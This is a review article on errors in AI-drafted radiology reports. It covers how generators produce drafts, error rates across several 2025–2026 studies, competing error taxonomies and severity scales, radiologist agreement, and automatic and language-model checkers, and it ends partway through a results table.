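# Automated detection and correction of errors in AI-generated radiology reports: what clinical-grade performance would require

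## How AI drafts radiology reports, and how often the drafts are wrong

A radiology report is the written account of a medical imaging examination, such as a chest X-ray or a CT scan. A radiologist, a doctor who specialises in reading these images, writes it for the doctor who ordered the examination, who often acts on the text without looking closely at the images. The two main parts are the findings and the impression. The findings describe what is visible, including normal structures, the location and severity of anything abnormal, and any change since an earlier examination. The impression gives the conclusion, usually in a few lines that answer the question that prompted the scan. Shorter sections give the reason for the examination, the technique, and the earlier examinations used for comparison.

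Sharma, Reynolds and colleagues (2025), in *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting*, put the number of diagnostic imaging examinations worldwide at about 4.2 billion a year. Tran, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in artificial intelligence for radiology report generation*, describe rising imaging volumes and a global shortage of radiologists. These pressures have led to interest in software that writes the first draft of a radiology report.

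### From image to signature

An AI system called a generator drafts a report from the scanner's images. A radiologist then reviews the draft alongside the images, deletes what is wrong, adds what is missing, and signs it, which makes it the official report. A checker, a system that looks for errors in reports written by people or AI, can run before the radiologist opens the draft or after the edits, just before the signature.

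Some of these products are not yet in clinical use. Aidoc's First Read, which drafts chest X-ray reports, received a Breakthrough Device Designation from the US Food and Drug Administration, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026). The designation speeds up the agency's review but does not authorise sale.

The generators discussed here are vision-language models, which take in images and text and produce text. One example is MAIRA-X, which Microsoft and Mayo Clinic built for chest X-rays. Its image encoder divides each X-ray into a grid of 37 by 37 patches and turns every patch into a list of numbers. A small connecting network converts those numbers into the form that the language model uses for words. The language model, which has 13 billion parameters, then produces the findings one word fragment at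 a time. Each fragment is a likely continuation of the image patches, the accompanying text, and the findings so far. The developers trained MAIRA-X on almost two million Mayo Clinic studies, adjusting it until its output resembled what radiologists had written.

That procedure does not require each sentence to match something in the image. If a phrase recurs in the training reports, the model becomes likely to produce it for almost any X-ray. For example, in MAIRA-X's training data, Sharma and colleagues found more than 200,000 very short reports of normal examinations and replaced each with the same stock text, which includes the words "No pneumothorax or pleural effusion". This is a sensible way to clean data, but it also makes that sentence very easy for the model to produce.

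AI drafts come to include false comparisons with earlier scans in much the same way. Radiologists often write that something is "unchanged" or "new since" a previous examination, so a generator trained on their reports can produce these phrases even when it receives only one image. Supplying the earlier image and report reduces these false comparisons, which is one reason MAIRA-X takes both as input.

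The remaining cause is weak use of the image itself. *Retrieval-Grounded Multi-View Reasoning for Clinically Reliable Radiology Report Generation* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes RG-MVR, a generator that predicts from the X-ray which findings are present and uses those predictions when writing the report. On 22 examinations from a hospital new to the system, the findings in its drafts barely matched those in the original reports, scoring 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the team replaced the predictions with correct findings taken from the original reports, the score rose to 0.46. Misreading the image therefore caused much of the failure, but far from all of it, since even with the correct findings the drafts fell well short of matching the original reports.

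### Four errors in one draft

In an invented example, a patient's chest X-ray shows a small left pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall, which can make the lung collapse), a left chest tube that drains the air, and a nodule in the right lung (a small round spot that may be cancer). The draft's findings section reads "small right pneumothorax, left chest tube, enlarged heart", but its impression reads "no pneumothorax".

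The draft contains four errors:

- The pneumothorax is on the wrong side, a laterality error.
- The heart is of normal size, so "enlarged heart" is an unsupported finding, often called a hallucination.
- The nodule appears nowhere in the text, which makes it an omission from the report.
- The impression contradicts the findings.

A reader with only the text could be sure only of the contradiction. A left chest tube beside a right pneumothorax might look odd, but a patient can have both. The contradiction is therefore a text-internal error, which a reader can recognise from the report alone. The other three errors are image-dependent and can be found only by comparing the report with the X-ray. Even for the contradiction, the text is not enough to determine the correction. Both conflicting statements are false here, and a checker that deleted the pneumothorax from the findings would make the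 report consistent but leave the patient's actual pneumothorax unreported.

Detection means flagging that a report contains an error, and correction means changing the text so that it becomes right. Researchers use three standard measures of detection. Sensitivity is the share of erroneous reports that the checker flags, specificity is the share of correct reports that it leaves unflagged, and positive predictive value is the share of its flags that point to a real error. All three require a reference standard, the judgement that settles whether a report was wrong. Positive predictive value also depends strongly on prevalence, the share of drafts that contain an error. When errors are rarer, a larger share of the same checker's flags are false alarms, even if its sensitivity and specificity are unchanged.

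### How often the drafts are wrong

How often AI drafts contain errors is hard to determine. The most detailed figures come from Sharma and colleagues' own study of MAIRA-X, which used 600 chest X-ray studies done at Mayo Clinic's Rochester campus in 2023. Nine radiologists, six senior and three in training, judged the original radiologist's report and a MAIRA-X report for each study, without knowing which was which. Three readers compared each report with the images, marked every sentence that needed changing and every missing sentence, and rated each error as critical or minor. An error was critical if it could affect the patient's care or if somebody would have to tell the treating doctor about it. The team dropped 39 studies with incomplete ratings, which left 561.

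Critical errors appeared in 4.6% of MAIRA-X's reports and 3.0% of the original reports, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.006). MAIRA-X's reports did worse mainly on omissions, with at least one in 12.7% of them compared with 8.0% of the originals. Sentence errors, which a reader can fix by rewording or deleting an existing sentence, appeared in 12.3% and 11.0% respectively. Pneumothorax was the most common subject of critical errors in MAIRA-X's reports, accounting for 18.1% of them, compared with 6.9% of those in the originals.

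In the AI reports, 97.4% of sentences were acceptable, compared with 97.7% in the originals. Because each report has many sentences, about one in five AI reports still needed some change, as did about one in six or seven originals.

The researchers enriched half of the 600 studies for lines and tubes, the catheters, drains and breathing tubes whose tips a radiologist has to locate. The other half followed the mix that Mayo Clinic expects in use, where roughly four studies in five have no such device. Both the AI reports and the originals were worse in the enriched half, so the pooled 4.6% probably overstates the rate in ordinary use at that hospital. The relative gap between them was also much narrower in that half. Readers flagged 214 distinct errors in AI reports and 197 in originals there, compared with 155 and 105 in the half that resembled ordinary use. These counts include both minor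 and critical errors.

MAIRA-X writes only the findings, so its error rates cannot include impressions that contradict the findings or omit something the findings describe.

Results were far less uniform in *Comparative evaluation of generative AI models for chest radiograph report generation* (Lim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which covered 478 patients who came to a Seoul hospital's emergency department with fever or breathing complaints and had a chest X-ray and a CT scan on the same day. Five generators wrote a report from each X-ray, with no clinical information or earlier images. Three chest radiologists rated these reports and the hospital's original report, unlabelled and in random order. In the table below, a "serious miss" is a discrepancy that the rater considered both inexcusable and clinically significant, the worst grade on the peer-review scale RADPEER. The last two columns use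 the CT scan to determine which findings were actually present.

| Who or what wrote the report | Serious misses | Acceptable as is or after minor edits | Hallucinated content | Pneumothoraces reported, of 9 | Nodules or masses reported, of 112 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 13.9% | 74.3% | 0.1% | 7 | 23 |
| AIRead | 5.3% | 84.5% | 0.3% | 7 | 41 |
| MedGemma | 16.8% | 71.4% | 5.4% | 2 | 30 |
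| MAIRA-2 | 24.5% | 65.6% | 17.4% | 5 | 8 |
| MedVersa | 25.9% | 63.7% | 12.3% | 4 | 4 |
| Lingshu | 43.0% | 41.1% | 11.0% | 0 | 1 |

AI drafts have no single error rate. When the same judges assessed reports on the same X-rays, the worst generator's rate of serious misses was eight times that of the best. The best generator, AIRead, did better than the hospital's radiologists, a notable result that calls for some caution. AIRead is a commercial model from Soombit.ai, which the paper lists among its authors' affiliations. The radiologists' reports had a median length of five words, so a rater could easily find something missing. A nationwide strike of junior doctors had also increased the specialists' workload for part of the period. AIRead's thoroughness also came with false alarms. It reported an enlarged heart in 89 of the 403 patients whose heart was of normal size on CT, while the radiologists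 did so in 7.

The results in the nodule column look poor for everyone, including radiologists, partly because they were judged against CT, which can detect nodules that an X-ray may not show.

Fan and colleagues report error rates at the high end of the range. Two physicians examined drafts for the 22 examinations from the unfamiliar hospital and found at least one wrong or unsupported statement in all 22 drafts from a baseline model and in 20 of the 22 from the improved system, RG-MVR. RG-MVR did reduce particular kinds of error. Unsupported comparisons with earlier scans fell from 20 drafts to 9, and unsupported statements about devices or procedures fell from 15 to 7. These figures are imprecise because there were only 22 cases, and the researchers call the exercise exploratory and could not verify the blinding. The two physicians' written notes on missed findings also matched word for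 word in 21 of 22 cases for both systems, which is hard to reconcile with two people working independently.

Other results published in 2026 lie between these extremes. *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), from the company Harrison.ai, reports an outside evaluation of its earlier model, Harrison.Rad 1. Raters found the drafts clinically acceptable in 65.4% of evaluations, compared with 79.6% for radiologists' reports. *MRI2Rep* (2026) tested reports for liver MRI, a harder task with many images per patient. Without knowing the reports' origin, two radiologists accepted 75% and 70% of the AI reports, and 95% and 100% of the originals. First Read had the lowest discrepancy rates of the year, 3.3% for chest X-rays and 2.4% for CT, according to company results in Imaging Technology News' *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (2026). These rates are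 for radiologists working with the drafts, so they don't measure how often the drafts themselves were wrong.

### Why the rates differ so much

Much of the variation in results comes from how closely the test data resemble the training data. MAIRA-X was trained on Mayo Clinic reports and tested on Mayo Clinic X-rays, with the earlier image and report supplied. MAIRA-2, its predecessor with the same basic architecture, was tested on single images from a Korean emergency department, although it was designed to use earlier scans as well. RG-MVR was trained on a large American collection, and its agreement score fell from 0.48 on held-out cases from that collection to 0.07 on cases from Dalian. The Dalian cases were also unusually difficult, since 21 of the 22 had an abnormality of the pleura or chest cavity. A hospital that buys a report generator is in a situation more like the Korean or Dalian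 test than the Mayo Clinic one, unless the vendor retrains the model on local reports.

The studies also count different things. Fan and colleagues counted every draft with at least one wrong or unsupported statement, however minor, while the 4.6% for MAIRA-X covers only errors that could matter to the patient. Lim and colleagues used "hallucination" for content that no one could derive from a single frontal X-ray, such as a comparison with an earlier scan or a remark about a phone call to the ward. A falsely reported enlarged heart would not qualify, because an X-ray can show heart size, and neither would any of the errors in the invented draft above.

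Automatic scoring widens the spread further because it usually compares the draft with the original report, not with the image. When Sharma and colleagues ran MAIRA-X on the American collection, even after extra training on it, an automatic judge rated only 61% of the model's statements as supported by the original report. Many of the rest may be true of the X-ray but left out of the report by the radiologist. In *Bridging semantics and clinical fidelity*, Alzughaibi (2026) tested the generator RadVLM on 3,000 chest X-rays and found an average overlap of 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1, between its findings and those in the original reports. For the same reason, this poor score does not mean that three quarters of the findings were wrong.

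Measured error rates also depend on who judges the reports. In the MAIRA-X study, about 80% of the flagged sentences and omissions in AI reports, and 85% of those in the radiologists' original reports, were flagged by only one of the three readers. Readers in training called more errors critical than their seniors did. To get a firmer figure, the three most senior radiologists reviewed every case that anyone had flagged as critical and decided by majority. The critical error rate fell to 3.1% for the AI reports and 1.2% for the originals. The AI rate went from about one and a half times the radiologists' rate to about two and a half times, because the review removed a larger share of the alleged critical errors in the originals.

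## What counts as an error, and how serious it is

Most of the alleged problems in the MAIRA-X study were flagged by only one of the three readers, so some may have been matters of opinion. Brady (2016), in *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, reserves "error" for cases where the right answer is beyond dispute and the radiologist should have reached it but did not. A discrepancy is a difference in which competent colleagues could defend either side. Surgery or an autopsy occasionally settles the matter, but the usual test is whether the report departs substantially from what the radiologist's peers would agree on. *Errors, discrepancies and underlying bias in radiology with case examples* includes a clear error, in which an on-call radiologist reported one fracture in a neck vertebra and missed another in the same bone.

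Radiologists disagree so often that disagreement alone is a poor sign of error. Brady cites a 2010 study in which three experienced radiologists re-read 60 abdominal and pelvic CT scans without seeing the first reports. They had major disagreements with a colleague's report in 26% of cases and with their own earlier report in 32%. Hindsight also changes what looks like an error. In another study Brady cites, reviewers examined earlier mammograms of women who later had breast cancer. They found signs of cancer in 41% when they didn't know the outcome and in 75% when they did.

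Differences of style are easier to set aside, though not entirely. Radiologists vary widely in how much they write about normal structures, so *CRIMSON* (Baharoon, Heintz and colleagues, 2026), an automatic score for chest X-ray drafts, leaves normal statements out of the comparison. *RadMatch* (Corbière, Machado and colleagues, 2026), a similar tool that also covers CT, ignores a missing normal statement only if it is routine. If the doctor ordered the scan to rule out a blood clot in the lungs and the draft leaves out "no pulmonary embolism", RadMatch counts a critical error.

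Justified uncertainty causes more trouble. A report also conveys how confident the radiologist is, as *Diagnostic error and bias in the department of radiology* points out, and "possible pneumonia" may be the most that an X-ray supports. A draft that turns this into "pneumonia" adds confidence that the image does not justify. Researchers have no common rule for such cases:

- Wang and Li (2026), in *HalluCXR*, a test of hallucinations in six vision-language models, never penalise a model for mentioning a finding that the original report hedged.
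- *A Clinical Evaluation of Conformal Prediction for Chest Radiograph Report Generation* (2026) treats hedged findings as not present in one of its scores.
- RadMatch marks a draft wrong if it hedges at all on a critical finding.

The choice can affect many reports. In HalluCXR, the labels drawn from the original reports mark pneumonia as present in 78 of the 856 X-rays and uncertain in 68.

### The main lists of errors

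The simplest list of error types comes from proofreading experiments, in which researchers introduce errors into a sound report and ask a checker to find them. It has five categories: omission (a missing finding or word), insertion (a wrong word or phrase added by accident), spelling error, side confusion, and "other", which includes errors in units and punctuation. Zou, Li and colleagues (2025), in *CorBenchX*, used the language model DeepSeek-R1 to produce 26,326 chest X-ray reports containing such errors. Spelling errors make up nearly a quarter of the errors introduced (7,119 of 29,448), although they are more typical of people than of report generators.

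Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance*, studied real reports by radiologists at two hospitals of Kunming Medical University in China. Their five categories cover only text-internal errors:

- Omission means that the findings describe something the impression leaves out, or that the impression gives a diagnosis the findings never describe.
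- Inconsistency means that the two sections contradict each other.
- Laterality confusion is a wrong side or orientation.
- Semantic errors are wrong words, typos and stray content.
- "Other" includes slips such as "5 cm" for "5 mm".

Comparing a report with a reference, the original human report used as an answer key, requires a different list of errors. Yu, Endo and colleagues (2023), in *Radiology Report Expert Evaluation (ReXVal) Dataset*, asked six radiologists to count six kinds of difference: a false finding, an omitted finding, a wrong location, a wrong severity, a comparison with an earlier scan that is not in the reference, and an omitted comparison. The radiologists reviewed 200 pairs of reports, with four candidates paired with the reference for each of 50 chest X-ray studies. The candidates were existing hospital reports, chosen because they scored highest against the reference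 on one of four automatic scores, although later papers sometimes call them AI-generated. ReXVal therefore records how radiologists judge differences between human reports and provides only indirect evidence about AI drafts. Ostmeier, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *GREEN*, built an automatic evaluator around the same six categories.

Rao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ReXErr*, set out to imitate the mistakes of generators. With three radiologists, and using annotated drafts from a generator of the time, they settled on 12 types of error, which GPT-4o then inserted into real reports, three at a time. Ten of the types are typical of AI drafts:

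- adding a device, inventing a finding or denying a real one;
- repeating a sentence or contradicting one;
- changing a device's name or position;
- changing a finding's severity, location or measurement.

The other two, typos and homophones ("know focal consolidation"), are human errors. None of the 12 error types simply deletes a finding. The closest is false negation, which changes "severe acute pulmonary edema" to "no pulmonary edema" but still leaves a sentence to check. A checker trained only on ReXErr would see no deliberately created examples of silent omissions, the kind of error on which MAIRA-X fell furthest behind radiologists.

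HalluCXR has eight error categories: fabrication, omission, spatial error, severity distortion, reasoning error, template overfitting (generic stock text), self-contradiction and detail fabrication. Wang and Li call all of them hallucinations, even omissions, which is much broader than the usual meaning, an unsupported finding. They recorded 44,888 errors across 15,408 answers from six models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash. Of these errors, 50% were fabrications and 30% were omissions. These shares do not apply directly to draft reports, because only a third of the answers were open descriptions of an X-ray and the rest were replies to yes-or-no questions or lists of possible diagnoses.

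### One draft under three schemes

The invented draft from the previous section places a left pneumothorax on the right, adds an enlarged heart, misses a nodule and concludes "no pneumothorax". The table classifies these mistakes, assuming the reference report is correct.

| Mistake in the draft | Kunming categories | ReXVal and GREEN | HalluCXR, with severity range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax on the wrong side | None, since the text alone cannot settle it | Wrong location | Spatial error, 2–3 |
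| "Enlarged heart" | Omission, since the impression leaves it out | False finding | Fabrication, 1–3 |
| Nodule missing from the report | None | Omission | Omission, 1–3 |
| Impression contradicts findings | Inconsistency | No category of its own; a rater might count an omitted pneumothorax | Self-contradiction, 1–2 |

The enlarged heart shows how much the schemes can differ. Under the Kunming definitions, the error is its omission from the impression, and the obvious correction would copy a false finding into the conclusion. HalluCXR caps self-contradictions at severity 2, but the contradiction here denies a pneumothorax, which can collapse a lung, and it could receive a 3 if classified as an omission.

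"Omission" therefore has two meanings. In the Kunming study it mainly means an omission from the impression, which a reader can find by comparing the impression with the rest of the report. In ReXVal, GREEN and HalluCXR it means an omission from the whole report, which can't be detected from the draft alone. CorBenchX's category can include both. If DeepSeek-R1 deleted a nodule from the findings but left it in the impression, a reader can detect the omission from the text, but if no other sentence mentioned the nodule, the reader needs the image.

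The language model Qwen3 caught 96% of the omissions in the Kunming reports, but that figure does not measure how many missing nodules it would catch. The Kunming omission category also includes diagnoses that appear only in the impression, some of which would be unsupported findings in an AI draft.

### Grading severity

Most studies use two grades of severity. The MAIRA-X readers separated critical errors from minor ones, and ReXVal separates clinically significant errors from insignificant ones. GREEN counts an error as significant if it could alter a clinical decision.

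RADPEER, the American College of Radiology's peer-review score, grew out of radiologists checking one another's work. In its four-point version, 1 means agreement and 2 to 4 mean a discrepancy, with higher scores for diagnoses that a competent reader should have made more readily. A letter after the number shows whether the discrepancy is likely to matter clinically. For an AI draft, clinical significance matters more than how excusable the miss was, because the patient is no better off if the error was understandable.

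RADPEER scores also depend heavily on who gives them. *A workstation-integrated peer review quality assurance program* reports that scores of 2 to 4 made up 2.9% to 4.4% of reviews in published studies, but 0.7% in the program's own pilot. Within one institution, the rate of 2s ranged from 0% to 7.3% among individual radiologists.

Finer scales try to tie the grade to what a doctor would do next. CRIMSON gives urgent findings a weight of 1, non-urgent findings that change management 0.5, findings that need no action 0.25, and expected or harmless findings 0. Its scale adapts the one in *ReFiSco*, a dataset in which radiologists corrected and graded reports for 60 chest X-ray studies. The patient's age and the reason for the scan can change the weight. For example, calcium in the aorta has a weight of 0 in a 75-year-old but may need action in a 25-year-old. An error in measuring a lung nodule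 is significant if it exceeds 2 mm for a nodule smaller than 6 mm, or 4 mm for a larger one.

HalluCXR's severity scale is less settled. Its taxonomy lists a real finding reported on the wrong side as an example of severity 2 and lets omissions range from 1 to 3, but the automated judge used a definition in which 3 means wrong treatment or a missed finding. Read literally, that definition makes every omission a 3, as well as any pneumothorax reported on the wrong side that leads to a drain being placed in the healthy side. Wang and Li report that the judge's grades came within one point of human grades in 97.1% of cases, but on a three-point scale only a 1 against a 3 differs by more than that. The human graders were two of the paper's co-authors, trained in clinical informatics.

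### How far radiologists agree

Agreement is highest when the error is in the text. In the Kunming study, two senior radiologists independently checked 95,582 reports from the first hospital and agreed on whether a report contained an error in 97.9% of cases. Most reports had no errors, so much of that agreement would be expected by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.78 at the first hospital and 0.85 at the second.

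The two experts' agreement on erroneous reports is more informative, and it was 79% at the first hospital. It is calculated the same way as the F1 score, a common measure of checkers that combines sensitivity and positive predictive value, so one expert marked against the other would have scored 0.79. Qwen3 scored 0.94 against the labels the two experts later agreed on, so its result depends partly on how they resolved their disagreements.

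Radiologists disagree more when they count the differences between two reports. Ostmeier and colleagues calculated that two ReXVal radiologists looking at the same pair of reports differed by 0.83 significant errors on average. Depending on which two radiologists were compared, the difference ranged from about 0.5 to almost 1.4. GREEN differed from the individual radiologists by 1.02 on average, only slightly more than they differed from one another.

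Radiologists find it even harder to agree on how serious an error is. Corbière and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 write three altered versions of each of 100 chest and abdominal CT reports, inserting up to seven errors per version, all meant to be clinically significant. Two radiologists then compared every version with the original, without knowing which errors the model had inserted. Their total error counts had a rank correlation of 0.69, where 1 means that both put the reports in the same order and 0 means no relation. For significant errors alone, the correlation was 0.40. The radiologists logged 1,582 errors and rated only 29% of them as significant. A test that assumes inserted errors are as serious as intended may therefore count many errors as significant that radiologists would not.

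A reference standard based on radiologists' reviews is limited by the reviewers' own errors. *Improving the Reliability of Peer Review Without a Gold Standard* (Äijö, Elgort and colleagues, 2024) measured this effect in a simulation where the true answer to every case was known. The 100 simulated radiologists had a true error rate of 17%, and simulated colleagues who also made mistakes reviewed their work. With one reviewer per case as the standard, the measured error rate was 9.4 percentage points too high, because the reviewers' mistakes were counted against the radiologists under review. Using the majority opinion of three reviewers reduced the excess to about 3 points.

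In the simulation, when the first radiologist called a scan normal and the reviewer saw a moderate abnormality, the reviewer was right 60% of the time and the first radiologist was right 34% of the time. In the remaining 6% of cases, both were wrong and the abnormality was severe.

If one radiologist supplies the reference standard for a checker, some of its apparent false alarms will be real errors that the radiologist missed, and some of its answers will be marked correct only because the radiologist made the same mistake. Using several independent readers and a fixed procedure for resolving disagreements reduces the problem. Studies should also report how well the readers agreed before resolving their disagreements, with separate figures for whether an error exists and how serious it is. A checker's severity grades need particular caution, because a high score against one radiologist may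 mean only that the checker has learned that radiologist's threshold for calling an error serious.

### Scores that compare a draft with a human report

Because expert reading is slow, most studies of generators use software to compare each draft with the reference report. CheXbert labels both texts for 14 common observations, such as pneumothorax or edema, and its score measures how well the two sets of labels match. The labels don't record side or size, so a right pneumothorax matches a left one. RadGraph breaks each report into a network of terms and the relations between them, and its score measures how much the two networks overlap. A wrong side can lower the RadGraph score, but it counts as one mismatch among many and gets no extra weight for being dangerous.

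GREEN comes closer to how a radiologist reads. Its language model, trained on GPT-4's analyses of 100,000 pairs of chest X-ray reports, lists the matching findings and the errors in each of the six categories. The score is the number of matching findings divided by the sum of matching findings and significant errors, so every significant error carries the same weight. If only the chest tube matches in the invented draft, and the wrong side, the enlarged heart and the missing nodule all count as significant errors, the score is 1/(1 + 3), or 0.25.

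That is the weakness that severity-weighted scores address. *Beyond Scalar Scores* (2026) tests automatic judges on pairs of reports from a benchmark called ReEvalMed, where a good judge must flag the significant errors and also let harmless variations pass. CRIMSON builds the weights into the score itself:

1. Each matched finding earns its weight, reduced if a detail such as the side is wrong.
2. The weights of false findings are subtracted.
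3. The result is divided by the total weight of the findings in the reference report.

A perfect draft scores 1. When the reference contains abnormalities, a blank template that calls everything normal scores 0, and a negative score means a radiologist would probably do better to start from the template.

For the invented draft, suppose the weights are 1 for the pneumothorax, 0.5 for the nodule, 0.25 for the chest tube and 0.5 for the false enlarged heart. The pneumothorax contributes 1/(1 + 0.5), or 0.67, because the draft puts it on the wrong side, and the tube contributes 0.25. Subtracting 0.5 for the heart and dividing by 1.75, the combined weight of the pneumothorax, nodule and tube, gives 0.24. If the judge instead relies on the impression, the pneumothorax counts as missing and contributes nothing, and the score drops to −0.2 after the rescaling that CRIMSON applies to negative results.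 The same draft therefore scores above or below a blank template depending on which of its contradictory statements the judge uses.

With GPT-5.2 as its judge, CRIMSON ranked reports in the same order as three radiologists in all 30 cases of the RadJudge test, while GREEN did so in 10. Baharoon and colleagues designed both CRIMSON and the test, so the result mainly shows that CRIMSON follows the principles they built into it. On ReXVal, the two scores performed almost equally, with rank correlations with radiologists' counts of significant errors of 0.61 to 0.71 for CRIMSON and 0.62 to 0.70 for GREEN, depending on the set of candidate reports.

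Harrison.ai plans its own score, C6, with weights that each hospital can adjust. According to the *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report*, emergency departments would put more weight on catching urgent findings, and cancer clinics on precise description and comparison with earlier scans. That is clinically reasonable, but C6 results would be comparable only if they used the same weights.

RadMatch applies the blank-template comparison to real generators. Corbière and colleagues tested 10 chest X-ray models on three datasets and 13 CT models on four, counting significant errors against the reference reports. On chest X-rays, 6 of 30 runs had fewer errors than the template, which uses no information from the image. On CT, 38 of 41 runs had more errors than the template, mostly because the models added more unsupported findings than they correctly reported. One CT model, Merlin, reported a hysterectomy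 in 86% of the cases where the reference report described a prostate.

Each of these scores measures a draft against the human report as if that report were correct, so a draft can lose points for including a true finding that the radiologist left out, as may have happened in the automatic scoring of MAIRA-X. If the draft and the human report both miss a nodule, the score includes no error. If the radiologist wrote "right pneumothorax" by mistake, a draft with the same mistake gets full credit and a correct draft loses points. The nodule counts from the Seoul study showed that gaps in human reports are not rare.

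RadMatch likewise treats anything the reference report does not mention as absent, and Corbière and colleagues estimated how much this could affect their CT results. On two of the datasets, even the model with the best chance of matching the template would have done so only if 43% to 69% of its unsupported findings were not really errors. Incomplete reference reports could therefore explain part of the gap, but probably not all of it.

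The more direct solution is to judge the human report as well. For *A Clinical Evaluation of Conformal Prediction for Chest Radiograph Report Generation*, two radiologists reviewed the images from 97 imaging studies and applied the same criteria to the original findings as to the generated reports, without assuming the originals were right. Each report needed 24 judgements, which helps explain why most research studies still rely on automatic comparison.

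## Errors that show in the text alone

Text-internal errors are the only kind that a checker can find without comparing the report with the images, which takes a radiologist's time. For example, the impression may contradict the findings or leave out something they describe, a nodule may measure 5 mm in one sentence and 5 cm in another, or the text may describe something anatomically impossible. Typing mistakes and transcription errors from dictation software also count.

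Because the task involves no image, any general-purpose language model can act as the checker, and researchers have tested many. Radiologists wrote nearly all the reports in these experiments, and a language model wrote the rest without an image, so none were drafts from a system that generates reports from images.

### How a language model finds a contradiction

The findings of the invented draft read "small right pneumothorax, left chest tube, enlarged heart", and its impression reads "no pneumothorax". A simple keyword search would find "pneumothorax" in both sections and miss the contradiction. The checker has to recognise that the findings affirm the condition and the impression denies it, which can depend on a small word some distance from the condition's name. *Multimodal Error Detection in Chest X-ray Reports* (Cheng, Wen and Lu, 2026) gives the example "no evidence of consolidation,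 pneumothorax, or pleural effusion", where a single "no" covers three findings.

A language model receives the task as a prompt, which is a written instruction followed by the report. In *Error Detection for PET/CT Radiology Reports*, Warr, Anthony and colleagues (2026) use one of the shortest prompts. They give the model the findings and the conclusion, ask "Is the conclusion consistent with the findings?" and allow only "true" or "false" as an answer. In *Large language models for error detection in radiology reports*, Salam, Stüwe and colleagues (2025) tell the model that it is a radiology specialist, list the kinds of error to look for and ask for a table of the errors it finds. In *Error Detection and Correction in Chinese Radiology Reports Using Large Language Models*, Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) also instruct the model to split up the report and review it sentence by sentence.

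For the invented draft, a sentence-by-sentence check would go roughly as follows:

1. "Small right pneumothorax" has a counterpart in the impression, "no pneumothorax". One affirms the condition and the other denies it, so the checker flags a contradiction.
2. "Left chest tube" has no counterpart. An impression need not list every tube, so the checker lets this pass, or at most asks why the tube and the pneumothorax are on opposite sides.
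3. "Enlarged heart" has no counterpart either. It is an abnormality, so the checker may flag it as an omission from the impression.

The models in the study by Zhou and colleagues return an analysis, the faulty fragment and a suggested revision. Here the fragment would be "no pneumothorax", the analysis would point to the pneumothorax in the findings, and the revision would probably be "small right pneumothorax". The flag would be correct, but that revision would be wrong because this patient's pneumothorax is on the left. The models would not flag the missed nodule, because no sentence mentions it.

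*RadCoT* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) turns this kind of review into six checks in a fixed order: anatomy and side, measurements, agreement across the report, agreement between findings and impression, completeness, and terminology. Checking the findings against the impression would catch the contradiction in the invented draft.

None of this makes the model follow a set logical procedure. It still produces a likely continuation of the prompt and the report, so small changes in wording can alter the result. Warr and colleagues changed only the order in which their prompt listed the two permitted answers. The share of error-free reports wrongly flagged rose from 16% to 71% for Google's Gemma 3 and from 15% to 35% for Qwen3, but fell from 28% to 25% for Llama 3.3.

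### The first tests

In an experiment published in *Radiology* in 2024, Roman Gertz and colleagues put 150 errors into 100 of 200 reports. According to AuntMinnie's *ChatGPT-4 matches radiologists in flagging errors on reports*, GPT-4 found 124 of the errors, or 82.7%. Senior radiologists found 89.3% on average, and attending radiologists and residents found 80%. The errors fell into the five proofreading categories that CorBenchX later used.

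Sending patient reports to an outside company raises privacy problems, so Salam and colleagues tested whether models that a hospital can run on its own computers would find errors as well as commercially hosted ones. Radiologists at University Hospital Bonn wrote 120 reports modelled on real ones, and a resident put 397 errors into 100 of them. GPT-4o found 88% of the errors and GPT-4 found 83%. Llama 3 and Mixtral, the two models with downloadable weights, found 79% and 73%. The four models produced one false alarm in a total of 80 checks of correct reports.

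This test was easier than clinical proofreading because every altered report contained at least two errors and the prompt named the five categories of error that the resident had inserted. The researchers also didn't count a comment as a false alarm if the model presented it as a suggestion, although a radiologist would still have to read it. Mixtral, for example, suggested giving a kidney stone's size in centimetres instead of millimetres.

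Another approach is fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on examples of the task. *Generative Large Language Models Trained for Detecting Errors in Radiology Reports* (Sun, Teichman and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of this approach. The team used GPT-4 to write 828 pairs of chest X-ray reports, each with a clean version and a faulty one, and to make faulty versions of 307 real reports. They fine-tuned Llama-3-70B on about four fifths of this material and tested it on the rest. Its F1 score averaged 0.780 across four error types, compared with 0.538 for the same model without fine-tuning and 0.683 for GPT-4. The fine-tuned model still missed 24% to 36% of the errors, depending on the type.

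GPT-4 did not always produce the intended error. Two reviewers checked a sample that included 48 reports meant to contain a wrong negation, such as "no evidence of emphysema" after findings that describe emphysema. They found the wrong negation in only 30. In most of the others, GPT-4 had left the finding out of the impression. Some of the labels used to train and test the model were therefore probably wrong.

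Sun and colleagues then ran the trained model and GPT-4 on 55,339 real reports from a New York hospital. Both models flagged the same type of error in 606 reports, and two radiologists reviewed 200 of these, 50 for each error type. Both radiologists confirmed the error in 99 reports, and only one did in another 64. The positive predictive value was therefore 49.5% (99 of 200) if both radiologists must confirm the error, or 81.5% (163 of 200) if one is enough. Nobody reviewed the other 54,733 reports, so the number of missed errors is unknown.

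### Three larger studies from 2026

*GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70 fail to detect clinically relevant errors* (Akinci D'Antonoli, Adams and colleagues, 2026) reports the least favourable results. A radiologist and a resident made four faulty versions of each of 256 real CT, MRI and X-ray reports, 1,024 in all. Each version contained one error, which two other radiologists confirmed was plausible and could matter to the patient. The models had to decide whether a report contained an error and, if so, which of four types it was, using a plain prompt with no examples or medical background.

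GPT-4.1 detected 66.5% of the errors and Llama 3.3 detected 54.0%. Adding up the results for the three kinds of scan gives these rates by error type:

| Inserted error | Example | GPT-4.1 | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong place in the body | A brain lesion moved to the other side | 68% | 52% |
| Impossible or nonsensical statement | "Metal calcifications" in the brain | 41% | 31% |
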